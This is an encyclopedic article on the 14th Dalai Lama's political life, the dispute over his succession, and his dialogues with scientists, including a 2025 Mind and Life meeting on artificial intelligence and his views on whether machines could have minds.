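# Tenzin Gyatso, the 14th Dalai Lama: Public Life and Engagement with Modern Science

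## Public life from recognition in Tibet to the dispute over his succession

Tenzin Gyatso, the 14th Dalai Lama, is a Tibetan Buddhist monk who became ruler of Tibet in 1950, at the age of 15. He fled to India in 1959 and has lived there since. He led the Tibetan government in exile until 2011 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1989. He has also spent decades talking with scientists and has encouraged laboratory research on meditation.

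"Dalai Lama" is the title of a line of Tibetan Buddhist leaders. Tibetans recognise each holder as the rebirth of the one before, and regard them all as manifestations of Avalokiteshvara, the bodhisattva of compassion (a being who seeks enlightenment for the sake of others). The line belongs to the Gelug school, whose formal head is a different monk, the Ganden Tripa. The 5th Dalai Lama founded a government in 1642, and from then on the Dalai Lamas were formally rulers as well as teachers. However, regents governed for years until each Dalai Lama came of age, and Mongol kings and later the Qing emperors of China acted as patrons and protectors. Beijing and the Tibetan exiles still disagree about what that patronage meant for Tibet's political status.

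### The search and the enthronement

The 13th Dalai Lama died in December 1933. The standard account of the search for his successor is the Office of the Dalai Lama's *Birth to Exile*. In that account, the head of his embalmed body turned from south to northeast, and the regent, looking into a sacred lake, saw three Tibetan letters, a monastery with a turquoise and gold roof, and a small house with odd guttering. A search party took the first letter to mean Amdo, the northeastern province, and in 1937 it reached a farmhouse in the village of Taktser. The party's leader had disguised himself as a servant, but a two-year-old named Lhamo Thondup called out the name of the leader's monastery. The monks returned days later with the 13th Dalai Lama's belongings mixed in with similar objects, and the boy picked the right one every time.

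All of that comes from Tibetan tradition, meaning the searchers and the people they told. The account doesn't give the number of objects or indicate that the monks holding them didn't know which was which. Details also vary between retellings. In the 1989 *Award ceremony speech* by Egil Aarvik, chairman of the Nobel Committee, the whole body had turned, and it faced east. The searchers also had a more ordinary lead. The Panchen Lama, the holder of another senior Gelug lineage, had been looking into reports of unusual children in the region and had given them three names, including that of the boy from Taktser.

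The events that followed are better documented. Ma Bufang, the warlord who governed the area, refused to let the child go without a ransom, and the Tibetans eventually paid several hundred thousand silver dollars. The party set out in July 1939, and the Tibetan government announced its recognition of the boy while they were still travelling. The Office of the Dalai Lama's *Chronology of Events* dates his arrival in Lhasa to 8 October 1939 and his enthronement to 22 February 1940. British and Chinese envoys attended the enthronement. The Chinese press then reported that China's envoy had announced the installation himself, a claim Tibetans have denied ever since. The anthropologist Melvyn Goldstein concluded that the Tibetans had arranged the whole selection to keep China out of it.

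### Monastic training, rebirth and emptiness

The boy began his lessons at five or six. He studied logic, medicine, Sanskrit grammar and the arts, but spent most of the time on Buddhist philosophy. His lessons included no modern science, and he learned about the outside world from tinkering with machines and from visitors such as the Austrian mountaineer Heinrich Harrer.

Monks learn this philosophy by debating it. The questioner stands and the defender sits. The questioner states a claim in a fixed form, with a subject, a predicate and a reason, such as "sound is impermanent, because it is a product." The defender can accept the claim, ask for a reason, deny that the reason is true of the subject (sound is not a product), or deny that the reason entails the predicate (some products last forever). The questioner wins by making the defender contradict something he has already accepted. In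 February 1959, at 23, the Dalai Lama passed his final debate examination before the assembled monks of Lhasa and received the Geshe Lharampa degree, the highest in the Gelug system and roughly comparable to a doctorate.

Two doctrines from this training matter for nearly everything he later discussed with scientists. The first is rebirth, the doctrine that a stream of consciousness continues from one life to another. In *Reincarnation*, a statement of September 2011, the Dalai Lama gives the traditional argument for it. On this argument, everything that arises needs a "substantial cause", the stuff it comes out of, as a pot comes out of clay. The nature of mind is clarity and awareness, and inanimate matter has neither, so mind cannot come out of it. The first moment of awareness in a new life must therefore come from earlier awareness, which existed before conception. He adds that some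 people remember past lives, and that no scientist he knows of has observed matter producing a mind.

The argument rests on the premise, which he calls self-evident, that only awareness can give rise to awareness. Anyone who thinks brains produce minds will reject that premise, leaving only the reported memories as evidence.

On this view, most beings are reborn involuntarily, driven by karma, the imprint of their past actions, but advanced bodhisattvas choose where and to whom they will be born. The Tibetan practice of searching for a dead teacher's rebirth depends on that possibility. Tibetans call a recognised rebirth a *tulku*. The Dalai Lama cautions that not every tulku is an advanced being and writes that some "are a disgrace".

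Emptiness is the thesis that things exist, but that none exists independently, by a nature of its own. A cart exists and carries hay, but it depends on its wheels, its axle, the carpenter's work and the people who treat it as a cart. Without these, no cart remains. Gelug philosophers hold that this is true of everything, including minds and persons. Emptiness is therefore compatible with rebirth, because a stream of consciousness can continue from life to life without a fixed self.

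### From Lhasa to exile

In October 1950 the Chinese army crossed into eastern Tibet. According to the Office of the Dalai Lama, it had 80,000 soldiers against a Tibetan army of 8,500. After consulting its state oracle, the Tibetan government gave the Dalai Lama full political power on 17 November, several years before the customary age. He sent missions to the United States, Britain and Nepal to ask for help, but all of them had to turn back.

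A fourth delegation went to Beijing and, on 23 May 1951, signed the Seventeen Point Agreement, under which Tibet accepted Chinese sovereignty and Beijing undertook not to alter the Tibetan political system or the Dalai Lama's position. His office maintains that the delegates had no authority to sign, that they signed under duress, and that the Chinese side forged the Tibetan seal. The first two claims are well supported. But the office's account omits that Tibet's National Assembly recommended acceptance that autumn, and that the Dalai Lama telegraphed his confirmation to Mao Zedong on 24 October. The confirmation may carry less weight because a foreign army was already in the country, but it does mean that the agreement rested on more than the delegates' signatures and a disputed seal.

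He tried to work within it for eight years. From July 1954 to June 1955 he toured China, met Mao several times and became a vice-chairman of the standing committee of China's legislature. By his own account, the development projects impressed him. He recalled that at their last meeting Mao moved his chair closer and told him that religion was poison. On a visit to India in 1956 he raised the idea of asylum, but the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, talked him out of it.

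By early 1959 Tibetans in the east were in revolt. The Chinese command invited the Dalai Lama to a dance performance on 10 March and asked him to come without armed guards. Tens of thousands of people, fearing a kidnapping, surrounded his summer palace to keep him from going. Shells landed outside the walls on 15 March. Two nights later he slipped out dressed as a common soldier, and he crossed into India on 31 March. The CIA, which had been training Tibetan fighters, helped with the escape. Chinese troops crushed the uprising in Lhasa, and Beijing dissolved the Tibetan government. On 18 April, at Tezpur in Assam, the Dalai Lama repudiated the Seventeen Point Agreement.

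Some 80,000 Tibetans followed him into exile. Many started out in road-building camps in the Indian hills before the exile leadership could settle them on farmland. India paid for Tibetan schools. The Central Tibetan Administration, the government in exile, moved to the hill town of Dharamsala in 1960 with about eighty officials. No state recognises it, but it runs departments including education, religion and home affairs, and answers to an elected parliament. The exiles also refounded around 200 monasteries and nunneries, among them the great Gelug teaching monasteries. In 1970 the Dalai Lama opened a library in Dharamsala for the manuscripts that refugees had carried out.

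### From independence to the Middle Way Approach

The exile government's policy was independence until 1979. The Dalai Lama had begun to doubt that policy around 1974, and he took up the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's later offer to negotiate on everything except independence. (Exile accounts date the offer to either 1978 or 1979.) The resulting policy, the Middle Way Approach, seeks real autonomy within China. *His Holiness's Middle Way Approach For Resolving the Issue of Tibet*, from the Office of the Dalai Lama, proposes a single self-governing unit covering all three traditional Tibetan provinces, with an elected legislature and executive and independent courts. Beijing would keep control of defence and the political side of foreign relations.

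He brought the idea to the outside world in two speeches. On 21 September 1987, before members of the US Congress, the Dalai Lama, in his *Address to the U.S. Congressional Human Right's Caucus*, proposed a five-point plan:

- Tibet would become a zone of peace.
- China would stop moving settlers in.
- China would respect Tibetans' human rights.
- China would restore the environment and stop making nuclear weapons and dumping nuclear waste there.
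- The two sides would open serious negotiations.

Beijing rejected the plan within two days, according to the Central Tibetan Administration. On 15 June 1988, at the European Parliament, the Dalai Lama (1988) expanded on the plan's last point in *Strasbourg Proposal 1988*. Tibet would govern itself "in association with" China, under a basic law and an elected chief executive. China could run Tibet's foreign policy and keep a limited number of military bases there until a regional peace conference met. Tibetans would vote on any deal in a referendum. He expected many of his own people to find this too moderate, and many did. The proposal opened a split between supporters of autonomy and supporters of independence that has not closed.

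Beijing offered talks that September but then refused to accept the proposal as their basis, according to the Central Tibetan Administration. In 1991 the exile side declared that it was no longer bound by the proposal, but it kept its Middle Way policy. In a 1997 poll of exiles, which also included some suggestions from inside Tibet, more than 64 per cent of the letters received backed the Middle Way or whatever the Dalai Lama decided. This is weak evidence of support for the policy itself, since the option also covered people who simply trusted him to decide. His envoys held nine rounds of talks with Chinese officials between 2002 and 2010 without reaching an agreement.

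### The Nobel Prize and Beijing's case against him

The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement of the Nobel Peace Prize for 1989* (1989) gives as its main reason that the Dalai Lama had consistently opposed violence in the struggle for Tibet and instead sought solutions based on "tolerance and mutual respect". It also credits him with a philosophy of universal responsibility that includes nature as well as people. Egil Aarvik, the committee's chairman, acknowledged that the policy was also practical, quoting the Dalai Lama's remark that for Tibetans violence "would be tantamount to suicide". But Aarvik went too far in calling the Tibetans the only exile community never to have set up a militant movement. CIA-backed Tibetan guerrillas raided across the border from Nepal through the 1960s, and in 1974 the Dalai Lama sent a recorded message asking them to lay down their arms.

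The Chinese government protested that Norway was supporting a "clique" out to divide China. *The 14th Dalai Lama* (Nobel Prize Outreach, 2026) describes the award as a defence of a minority's rights within China's borders, not an endorsement of independence.

Beijing's basic charge against the Dalai Lama is still that he is a "splittist." Chinese officials argue that Tibet has long been part of China, that he headed a system of serfdom which the Communist Party abolished, and that he incited the unrest of 2008. They also say that the "genuine autonomy" he seeks for all Tibetan areas, about a quarter of China's territory, amounts to independence. The Dalai Lama has replied that he and his colleagues decided in the 1970s not to seek separation and have kept to that decision. On serfdom, he has said that the old society needed reform and that he had begun to reform it. The historian Robert Barnett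 accepts that serfdom may have existed but finds no good evidence, outside circles close to the Chinese government, of the extreme abuse that the charge implies.

The Dalai Lama's stated aims stop short of independence, but he won't say, as Beijing wants him to, that Tibet was always Chinese. His office describes Tibetan independence as "a historical fact" in its summary of the Middle Way. Under his proposals, Beijing would also have to accept elected government and independent courts in a region the Party controls. That is probably the harder obstacle, and no assurance from him could remove it.

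In 2011 he gave up political office. He wrote to the exile parliament on 14 March asking it to take over his powers, and on 29 May he signed them over to an elected leader, whose title is now Sikyong. This ended the Dalai Lamas' political role, which dated back to 1642, so his successor will inherit only a religious position.

### The dispute over Dorje Shugden

His sharpest conflict with other Tibetan Buddhists concerns Dorje Shugden, or Dolgyal, a spirit that some Gelug monks revere as the protector of their school. The Dalai Lama propitiated the spirit as a young man, and one of his tutors, Trijang Rinpoche, was devoted to it. He gave up the practice in the 1970s and began to speak against it. In 1996 he asked those who continued it not to attend his tantric initiations. He argues that the practice reduces Buddhism to spirit worship and that it is sectarian, because in Shugden lore the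 spirit punishes Gelug followers who take up the teachings of other schools. He also considers it harmful to the Tibetan cause.

Shugden's followers, the most vocal of them in the New Kadampa Tradition, a movement founded in England, answer that they are continuing a practice taught by their own teachers and the Dalai Lama's, and they accuse him of religious persecution. Monasteries expelled monks who would not renounce the spirit, and some shops and clinics put up signs turning devotees away. The Dalai Lama says that he only gives advice, which people are free to ignore. His advice is not formally binding, but when an abbot enforces it, a Tibetan monk in exile can hardly distinguish it from a ban.

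In 1997, attackers murdered a prominent critic of Shugden practice and two of his students in Dharamsala. Indian police suspected Shugden followers, but no court has convicted anyone. In 2015, Reuters reported that the Chinese Communist Party had been backing the Shugden movement to discredit the Dalai Lama. That backing may help explain why the protests grew so large, but it doesn't settle whether the devotees' complaints were fair.

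### The books

He is credited with well over a hundred books, many of them edited from talks. His memoir *My Land and My People* (1962) put Tibet's case to the world soon after his escape, and a second, *Freedom in Exile* (1990), retold the story at greater length and with more humour after the Nobel Prize. *Ethics for the New Millennium* (1999) and *Beyond Religion* (2011) argue that ethics can rest on compassion and the wish to avoid suffering, without relying on religious belief, including his own. His best-known books are popular works written with others. In *The Art of Happiness* (1998), the psychiatrist Howard Cutler interviews him and supplies much of the text. *The Book of Joy* (2016) records a week of conversation with Archbishop Desmond Tutu. *The Universe in a Single Atom* (2005) is his book on science.

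In his political testament, *Voice for the Voiceless* (2025), the Dalai Lama recounted seven decades of dealings with Beijing and wrote that his successor would be born in the free world, meaning outside China.

### Who will recognise the next Dalai Lama

For years he had left open whether he would have a successor. In 2011 he promised to consult Tibetans about this when he was about ninety. His office released his answer on 2 July 2025, four days before he turned ninety. In *Statement Affirming the Continuation of the Institution of Dalai Lama*, the Dalai Lama (2025) confirmed that the institution would continue, citing requests from Tibetans inside and outside Tibet and from Buddhists across the Himalayas, Mongolia, Russia and China. According to the statement, the Gaden Phodrang Trust, part of his office, has "sole authority" to recognise the next holder, and should consult the heads of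 the Tibetan Buddhist traditions and follow past custom.

China's Foreign Ministry replied the same day. It said the search for a successor must take place inside Chinese territory, with lots drawn from a golden urn and approval by the central government, according to Zhou (2025) in *China refutes 14th Dalai Lama's claim of finding a successor*. For legal authority, Beijing relies on a 2007 order that requires state approval for every recognised rebirth. It also argues that China's central government has conferred the title on every holder since the 5th and that the title's legitimacy comes from this, as China Daily's *Dalai Lama's claims of reincarnation contested* (2025) reports.

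Qing officials proposed the urn lottery after their troops drove a Nepalese army out of Tibet in the early 1790s. Six Dalai Lamas have taken office since then. By the present Dalai Lama's count, lots were drawn only for the 11th and the 12th, and the 12th had already been recognised by then. He says that a drawing was announced for the 10th to humour the Qing but never held, and that the 9th, the 13th and he himself were recognised without one. In July 2025, The Wire reported, China's ambassador to India acknowledged that the present Dalai Lama was exempt from the lottery. Beijing treats such exemptions as proof of its authority, reasoning that only a government with the power to require the urn could waive it. The Dalai Lama replies that nobody asked China in 1939. On either account, skipping the lottery so often weakens the case that it is a fixed requirement.

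He also objects that a party that denies rebirth should not certify reincarnations. He has said that an advanced bodhisattva can produce an "emanation" before dying, which would in principle let him name a successor in his lifetime. The 2025 statement does not take up that option.

The dispute over the Panchen Lama is a precedent for what may happen. In 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old, Gedhun Choekyi Nyima, as the new Panchen Lama. Chinese authorities took the boy away within days, and he has not appeared in public since. They then installed another child, chosen by drawing lots. Panchen Lamas have traditionally helped to recognise Dalai Lamas, so Beijing already has its own Panchen Lama who could endorse the next Dalai Lama.

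In late 2026 the Dalai Lama is 91, neither side has named a successor, and his office has scheduled a long-life ceremony for February 2027. A US law of 2020 provides for sanctions on Chinese officials who interfere in the succession, and Andhrajyothy's *దలైలామా వారసుడిని నిర్ణయించేదెవరు?* (2026) reported a new clash between Washington and Beijing over it on 26 November. India has been more cautious. One of its ministers said in 2025 that only the Dalai Lama could decide, but the foreign ministry then said that it takes no position on matters of faith. Penpa Tsering, the current Sikyong, was in Washington in mid-November. He told the news agency IANS, in Prokerala's *China wants to control next Dalai Lama* (2026), that Beijing believes it can control Tibet by controlling the next Dalai Lama. If neither side gives way, the most likely result is two children with the same title, one in China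 and one outside it.

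## How his conversations with scientists began and how they are run

The Dalai Lama learned science informally, from instruments, visitors and physicists who taught him in person. Since 1987 he has also met scientists at the Mind and Life dialogues, many of them at his residence in Dharamsala.

### What he knew before 1987

One of the instruments was a telescope that had belonged to the 13th Dalai Lama. Tenzin Gyatso looked at the moon through it, saw mountains casting shadows, and realised that the sun was lighting them, although the scriptures described the moon as shining by its own light. He told this story to students in Japan, according to the Office of the Dalai Lama's *Discussing the Role of Science and Technology at Chiba Institute of Technology* (2013).

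On the night of 15 August 1950, a magnitude 8.6 earthquake, one of the strongest ever measured, shook Lhasa. Witnesses heard what sounded like distant explosions and saw a glow in the sky. Tibetans regarded earthquakes as evil omens, but the Dalai Lama, then 15, wanted a scientific explanation and asked Heinrich Harrer for one. Harrer improvised an explanation that attributed everything, including the noises and the glow, to physical forces. The boy didn't think they could explain all of it. In his 1990 memoir, he still found it easier to believe that something metaphysical had happened, beyond the reach of science.

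He has kept this way of thinking alongside his interest in science. At a divination ceremony in February 2000, a few weeks before the eighth Mind and Life dialogue, he predicted that a devastating earthquake would hit Dharamsala within a year. Senior lamas and the state oracle agreed, and Tibetan monasteries held prayers to avert it. No such earthquake hit Dharamsala, though one in Gujarat, far to the south, killed around 20,000 people in January 2001. Because the monasteries had prayed to prevent the Dharamsala earthquake, its absence could not count as evidence against the prediction.

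He had little chance to study science in his first years of exile. His English was limited, he had few scientific books, and he probably learned mainly by questioning visitors who were not experts. On his first trip to the West, in 1973, he met the philosopher of science Karl Popper in England, but the language barrier ruled out a serious discussion. When he considered pursuing science further, an American Buddhist friend warned him that it was the "killer of religion". After thinking about it, he decided that Buddhism and science need not conflict, because Buddhists, like scientists, investigate reality and reason about it.

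He began with physics. In 1979 he became friends with the quantum physicist David Bohm, and they talked often until Bohm's death in 1992. On 30 August 1983 he visited CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and saw the experiment in which physicists had discovered the W and Z bosons (the particles that carry the weak nuclear force) a few months earlier. According to CERN, some of its physicists then gave short talks, and the two sides compared their views. At the Dalai Lama's request, a group that included the theorist John Bell compared the physicists' vacuum with Buddhist emptiness.

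A discovery about the quantum vacuum would neither support nor undermine the Buddhist idea of emptiness. The vacuum is a particular physical state, with no particles but with measurable properties. Emptiness is a thesis about how everything exists, so it applies to a rock as much as to the space around it. The two are tempting to compare because neither term means sheer nothingness.

His most systematic teacher was Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a German physicist who had been Werner Heisenberg's assistant in the 1930s. They met at a conference in Bavaria in 1986 and kept up the conversation for about twenty years. Von Weizsäcker gave him several two-day tutorials on quantum physics and its philosophical implications.

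In the 1980s the Dalai Lama discovered that another Tibetan, Gendun Chöpel, had taken an interest in science before him. Chöpel, a monk from the Dalai Lama's home province, had written an open letter from India in the 1940s urging Tibet's Buddhist thinkers to take science seriously, but they ignored it. The Tibetan government imprisoned Chöpel after his return to Lhasa, and he died in 1951.

The Dalai Lama admits to a large gap in his knowledge of mathematics and statistics. In physics, he can discuss what a theory implies but has to trust others about whether the equations support it. The gap matters even more in psychology and brain research, where most findings are statistical. A listener who can't judge whether a difference between two groups might be due to chance has to rely on others to tell solid results from weak ones.

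### The first Mind and Life dialogue

The first dialogue began on 23 October 1987 in the living room of his Dharamsala residence and lasted five days. Francisco Varela, a Chilean neuroscientist, and Adam Engle, an entrepreneur, organised it. Varela planned the scientific side, including the choice of guests, and continued to coordinate it for years. The two men incorporated the Mind and Life Institute in 1990, with Engle as founding chairman. Engle said that its silent motto was "impeccable". The institute wanted respected scientists to take part, partly to prevent scepticism from other academics.

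The subject was Buddhism and the cognitive sciences. The guests included Eleanor Rosch, a cognitive psychologist, and Jeremy Hayward, who later edited the conversations with Varela as *Gentle Bridges* (1992). In *Buddhism Meets Science*, Thupten Jinpa recalls that he was there as a translator, had trained in Buddhist philosophy and debate but not in science, and was rather sceptical about what would come of it.

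The Dalai Lama asked questions as well as answering them. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, highlighted some of his questions from the book. He asked whether anything fundamental separates a rock from the matter that becomes flesh at the subatomic level. He also asked whether a proton that lasts for billions of years might still be changing from moment to moment. The second question comes from his training, since Buddhist philosophers hold that things which seem to last are changing at every instant.

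By the second dialogue, in 1989, the participants had come to see the meetings as an exchange between two traditions of inquiry rather than one man's private conversations. As Jinpa describes it, they agreed that neither side would try to reduce the other to its own terms, that both would be open to learning, and that their shared purpose would be to serve humanity.

A session with the Dalai Lama usually starts with a scientist presenting research to him. Translators work between English and Tibetan, and he interrupts when he has a question or an objection. A general discussion follows. The Office of the Dalai Lama's *Meeting with Mind & Life* (2022) describes a recent session with about 180 people in the room. A moderator introduced the presenters one at a time, the Dalai Lama commented during their talks, the presenters questioned him, and a scholar of Buddhism summed up.

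That meeting involved much less cross-examination than the one in 1987. When the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained how culture had shaped human genes, the Dalai Lama replied that what mattered was the oneness of humanity. The psychologist Molly Crockett began her talk by telling him that she had agreed with everything he'd said so far. He was 87, and this account comes from his own office's news report, which may leave out the sharper exchanges. *Gentle Bridges* contains more argument between Buddhism and science than that report does.

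### What each side wanted

Varela hoped that Buddhism would contribute to science in two ways. First, it could offer a way to combine first-person methods, in which trained observers examine their own experience, with third-person methods, which measure the mind from outside. A brain scan shows activity but not what the experience is like, and Varela thought skilled meditators could describe their experience precisely enough to help interpret the measurements. Second, he believed that Buddhist thought contains a view of the material world with no Western counterpart, and that learning about it might help physicists rethink assumptions that were blocking progress, for instance in the search for a single theory of all physical forces.

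The institute also expected benefits for Buddhism. If the Dalai Lama took science seriously, other monks might follow, and new ideas might revive Tibetan philosophy. The dialogues later led to laboratory research and monastic science classes, which fit Varela's first hope and the institute's plans much better than they fit Varela's hope for physics.

According to the Office of the Dalai Lama's *Mind & Life Dialogue XXXIX* (2025), Jinpa attributes two aims to the Dalai Lama. The first is to widen scientific inquiry beyond its material paradigm to include the mind and lived contemplative experience. The second is for science to serve humanity, which in the Dalai Lama's view requires compassionate motives.

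He pursues the first aim already convinced that the mind is more than the brain's activity. On the second day of the 2022 meeting, the Office of the Dalai Lama reports, he told the scientists that the mind "is not a product of the brain" and offered twins as evidence, since they share a womb yet differ in character. This is a poor argument, because even identical twins have different experiences and are subject to different accidents of development, so their differences don't require a non-physical cause. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson, who has worked with him for decades, didn't raise this objection. He replied that the idea that mind and brain are identical is a belief, not an established fact, and that scientists had made no real progress on the question in a century.

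### Weaknesses of the format

Friendly exchanges like that one are one reason to be careful about treating the dialogues as a test of Buddhist ideas. Even outside the dialogues, guests have tended not to challenge his answers. In 1989, the astronomer Carl Sagan asked him what Buddhists would do if science contradicted them, and did not challenge his reply.

Another difficulty is that neither side hears the full range of the other's views. The Dalai Lama speaks as a scholar of the Gelug school, and Buddhists from other traditions dispute many of the positions he presents. Tibetan philosophers have argued about some of them for centuries. A neuroscientist hearing "the Buddhist view" for the first time has no way of knowing this. The Dalai Lama has the same problem when one or two researchers summarise a whole field for him. The organisers try to give him mainstream science, but mainstream researchers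 disagree too, and he and the monks with him usually can't tell which claims others in the field would reject.

Many scientific concepts also have no settled Tibetan name, and many Buddhist ones have no English equivalent, so the translators have to find words mid-conversation. They and the Buddhist scholars often simplify a doctrine to keep the discussion moving. Two people can then appear to agree because they are using the same word for different things. "Cognition" is a likely example. Many cognitive scientists would say that a machine can have cognition, in the sense of processing information, without being conscious. In the 1987 discussion of computers, the Dalai Lama treated cognition as something only a stream of consciousness can have.

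### The 2025 dialogue on artificial intelligence

The 39th dialogue, "Minds, Artificial Intelligence, and Ethics", took place in Dharamsala from 14 to 16 October 2025, with more than 120 people attending. It was closer to an academic conference than to the living-room conversation of 1987. There were six two-hour sessions. Each speaker had ten minutes, the panel then talked among themselves, and the audience asked questions after a break. The last session was a summary. The Mind & Life Institute (2025) lists the other five as follows, leaving aside the facilitators:

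| Session | Main question | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Minds | What distinguishes living minds from artificial ones? | Khangser Rinpoche, Shaun Gallagher, Murray Shanahan |
| (Dis)entanglement and meaningful relationships | How closely are human minds bound up with artificial ones? | Peter Hershock, Anat Perry, Geshé Lodoe Sangpo |
| Collective narratives and possible futures | Do stories about AI make themselves come true? | Thupten Jinpa, Luc Steels, Emily Bender |
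| Diversity and ethics | Is it possible to build ethical values into AI? | Iason Gabriel, Merve Hickok, Geshé Thabkhe, Sasha Luccioni |
| Education | What is AI doing to young people's minds? | Ani Choyang, Robert Cummings, Chiara Mascarello |

The session on narratives caused the most argument, according to *Compassion at the Frontier*, an account by attendee Chris Scammell (2025). Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued that "AI" does not name any coherent set of technologies. She prefers "automation", which prompts people to ask who is automating what, and whose labour the system depends on. Steels, an AI researcher from Brussels, thought that developers were chasing a religious idea, an all-knowing god, and would therefore sacrifice almost anything to get there first. Crockett, who chaired the session, called techno-optimism a form of pessimism about people. She argued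 that if a chatbot can replace a therapist, people start to see a therapist's empathy as a chore to hand over.

Then a man in the audience who runs an AI company stood up to object. He said he would rather not see advanced AI built, but nearly all of the ten most valuable companies were building businesses on it, and this was happening regardless of what anyone said about it. He said the systems were extremely capable and frightened him, and he didn't care whether they were conscious.

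He had a point that the panel's approach tends to miss. Calling a system "automation" may clarify who is responsible for it, but doesn't change what it can do. But the companies' value shows how much investors expect from AI, which is weaker evidence of what it can do. The session would have been better with a speaker who was building the most advanced systems. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Shanahan and Gabriel, were at the dialogue but spoke on other panels. Jinpa had conceded in his opening remarks that he couldn't be sure what was real and what was hype without access to the research.

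Emily Bender (2025) wrote in *Reflecting on "AI" in the Himalayan foothills* that many participants in the dialogue used "AI" all week without defining it. Some seemed to mean ChatGPT and similar programs, others an imagined future mind, and others a loose range of technologies. At the end of the first session, a monk or nun in the audience asked, "What is AI?" Bender's criticism is fair, because the answers to most of the dialogue's questions depend on what "AI" means. For example, whether a chatbot in use in 2025 felt compassion is a different question from whether any machine ever could.

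The speakers also differed on whether AI is just a tool. Hershock, a philosopher at the East-West Center in Hawaii, said it is a tool only up to a point, because people lose the freedom not to use a technology once it is so widespread that they can't avoid its effects. He regarded AI as an active partner that amplifies human intentions. He worried most about attention, and argued that people can't freely form intentions either when algorithms control their attention.

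Gallagher warned against confusing simulated compassion with real compassion. A chatbot that produces the words "I feel compassion for you" has given no evidence of feeling any. Perry, a psychologist, described an experiment at an online therapy company where users rated AI-assisted replies as more empathic than human ones until they learned where the replies came from. She concluded that human attention may be valuable because it is limited. The experiment suggests that people care who or what produces the words, but it also shows that they couldn't tell from the words alone. Geshé Thabkhe, a monk from Sera Jey monastery, was more hopeful about design. He wanted compassion training for developers, contemplative texts in the training data and ethical values in the systems.

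Geshé Lodoe Sangpo, of Ganden Jangtse monastery, said that AI cannot love but can help people love better. Steels, summing up on the last afternoon, reported a general view that human beings were far beyond current machines and would remain so for the foreseeable future. That judgement, made in October 2025, has not held up for many kinds of intellectual work.

The Dalai Lama received the participants on 17 October, the day after the sessions ended. In the remarks his office published, he praised dialogue as more helpful than performing rituals, recommended Buddhist logic to scientists and said that understanding the mind matters because it underpins life, but he did not mention AI.

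### His own remarks on machines and minds

He has usually given short answers when asked directly about AI or robots. In 2013 a Japanese roboticist asked him whether a robot could ever emulate emotional responses. He doubted that a robot would take the initiative as people do, but added that it remained to be seen. The Office of the Dalai Lama's *Interacting with Youth Global Leaders* (2019) reports that he called AI very helpful in many applications and said he did not expect it to take over, because human intelligence creates it. That reason is weak, because a system can outperform the people who made it, as chess programs do.

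At the 2022 meeting, the researcher Abeba Birhane began by asking him whether he owned a computer, and he didn't. She told him that facial recognition makes far more mistakes with people of colour than with white people, and that technology companies care more about profit than fairness. He replied that people should be in charge of machines and not slaves to them, and that human values should guide technology. This is his general view of technology, and it doesn't address whether a machine could have a mind.

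He had discussed that question at much greater length in 1987. *Could the Dali Lama Reincarnate in a Computer?* (2016), a blog post, reproduces the exchange from *Gentle Bridges*. The Dalai Lama asked whether computers were simply metal, plastic and circuits. Varela answered that the pattern mattered, not the substance. The Dalai Lama then said it was very difficult, even for a Buddhist, to deny that such a thing was alive or had cognition. He said consciousness would not arise from the machine's matter, but an existing stream of consciousness might come into it.

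Hayward asked whether there always had to be an earlier stream of consciousness. The Dalai Lama said yes, since no new cognition can arise without one. But he couldn't rule out that a stream of consciousness would enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right. He joked that a scientist who had spent a lifetime on computers might be reborn in one. Rosch asked whether a great yogi, dying in front of the best computer available, could project his consciousness into it. He said yes, if the computer had become able to serve as a physical basis for consciousness, but that they would have to wait and see.

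A version of the joke still circulates. In *Will the next dalai lama be a machine?* (Religion News Service, 2025), the scholar Elaine Lai recalls a playful comment from almost two decades earlier that the next Dalai Lama might be a machine. She gives no source for the comment, and the 1987 joke was about a scientist.

His position in 1987 follows from the doctrine of rebirth. He thought a computer could house a mind but never produce one, just as a human embryo houses a mind it didn't produce. He therefore disagreed both with people who think the right program would be enough for consciousness and with those who think consciousness requires living tissue. He didn't offer a test for whether a computer is conscious. A computer with a stream of consciousness might behave exactly like one without, so it isn't clear what anyone would look for.

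His openness is also hard to reconcile with the advice that Jinpa, his translator for four decades, gave in 2025. Jinpa told the narratives session never to attribute sentience to a machine, because doing so undermines the special place of human sentience and makes it easier to dehumanise people. Jinpa's rule concerns the effects of language, and may be wise for chatbots that merely imitate feeling. But if a stream of consciousness ever entered a computer, anyone following the rule would be denying what the Dalai Lama's own account would recognise as a real mind.

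## What The Universe in a Single Atom accepts from science and what it reserves

In *The Universe in a Single Atom* (2005), published eighteen years after the first Mind and Life dialogue, the Dalai Lama sets out how far he thinks Buddhists should defer to scientists. He traces his interest in science to curiosity about a technological world that was foreign to him, but much of the book is an argument that starts from a rule in the prologue. If scientific analysis conclusively shows that a Buddhist claim is false, Buddhists must "accept the findings of science and abandon those claims".

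In *Science Without Borders* (2005), Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, welcomed the rule as good news for Carl Sagan, who had complained in 1987 that he couldn't recall anyone in politics or religion changing their mind because of a good argument. The rule also has roots in classical Indian Buddhist thought, which gives direct perception more authority than inference or scripture, as Mandala's *A Gift of Insight* (2018) explains.

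The Dalai Lama limits what counts as "conclusively" disproving a claim with what he calls the principle of the scope of the negation. He argues that failing to find something is different from finding that it does not exist. The failure disproves its existence only if the method would have found it if it were there. Jinpa (2010), in *Buddhism and Science*, gives the example of a bear in a room. Looking around is enough to rule out a bear, but not a virus.

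### Where the principle comes from

Tsongkhapa, the founder of the Gelug school, worked out the principle around 1400 to deal with a problem about emptiness. A philosopher who searches a cart for something that makes it a cart by its own nature will find nothing, and an objector might conclude that the cart has been refuted. Tsongkhapa replied that the search refutes only a cart with a nature of its own, because that is all the philosopher was looking for. In the same way, he argued, not seeing a sound is no evidence that the sound doesn't exist. Gendun Chöpel, the monk who urged Tibetans to take up science in the 1940s, later disputed Tsongkhapa's reasoning, so the principle is contested among Tibetan philosophers too.

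The Dalai Lama was already applying this principle to rebirth in *The Opening of the Wisdom-Eye*, which he finished in 1963. He wrote there that "the non-perception of something does not prove its non-existence" and added that modern instruments reveal many things that earlier generations could not see. The principle came from his monastic training, and he settled on it as a defence of rebirth when he had met very few scientists and long before he knew much about what they could detect.

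In 2005 he compared it to Karl Popper's idea of falsifiability. The comparison is only partly apt, because Popper also held that a claim no observation could refute is not scientific, and rebirth, as the Dalai Lama presents it, seems to be such a claim.

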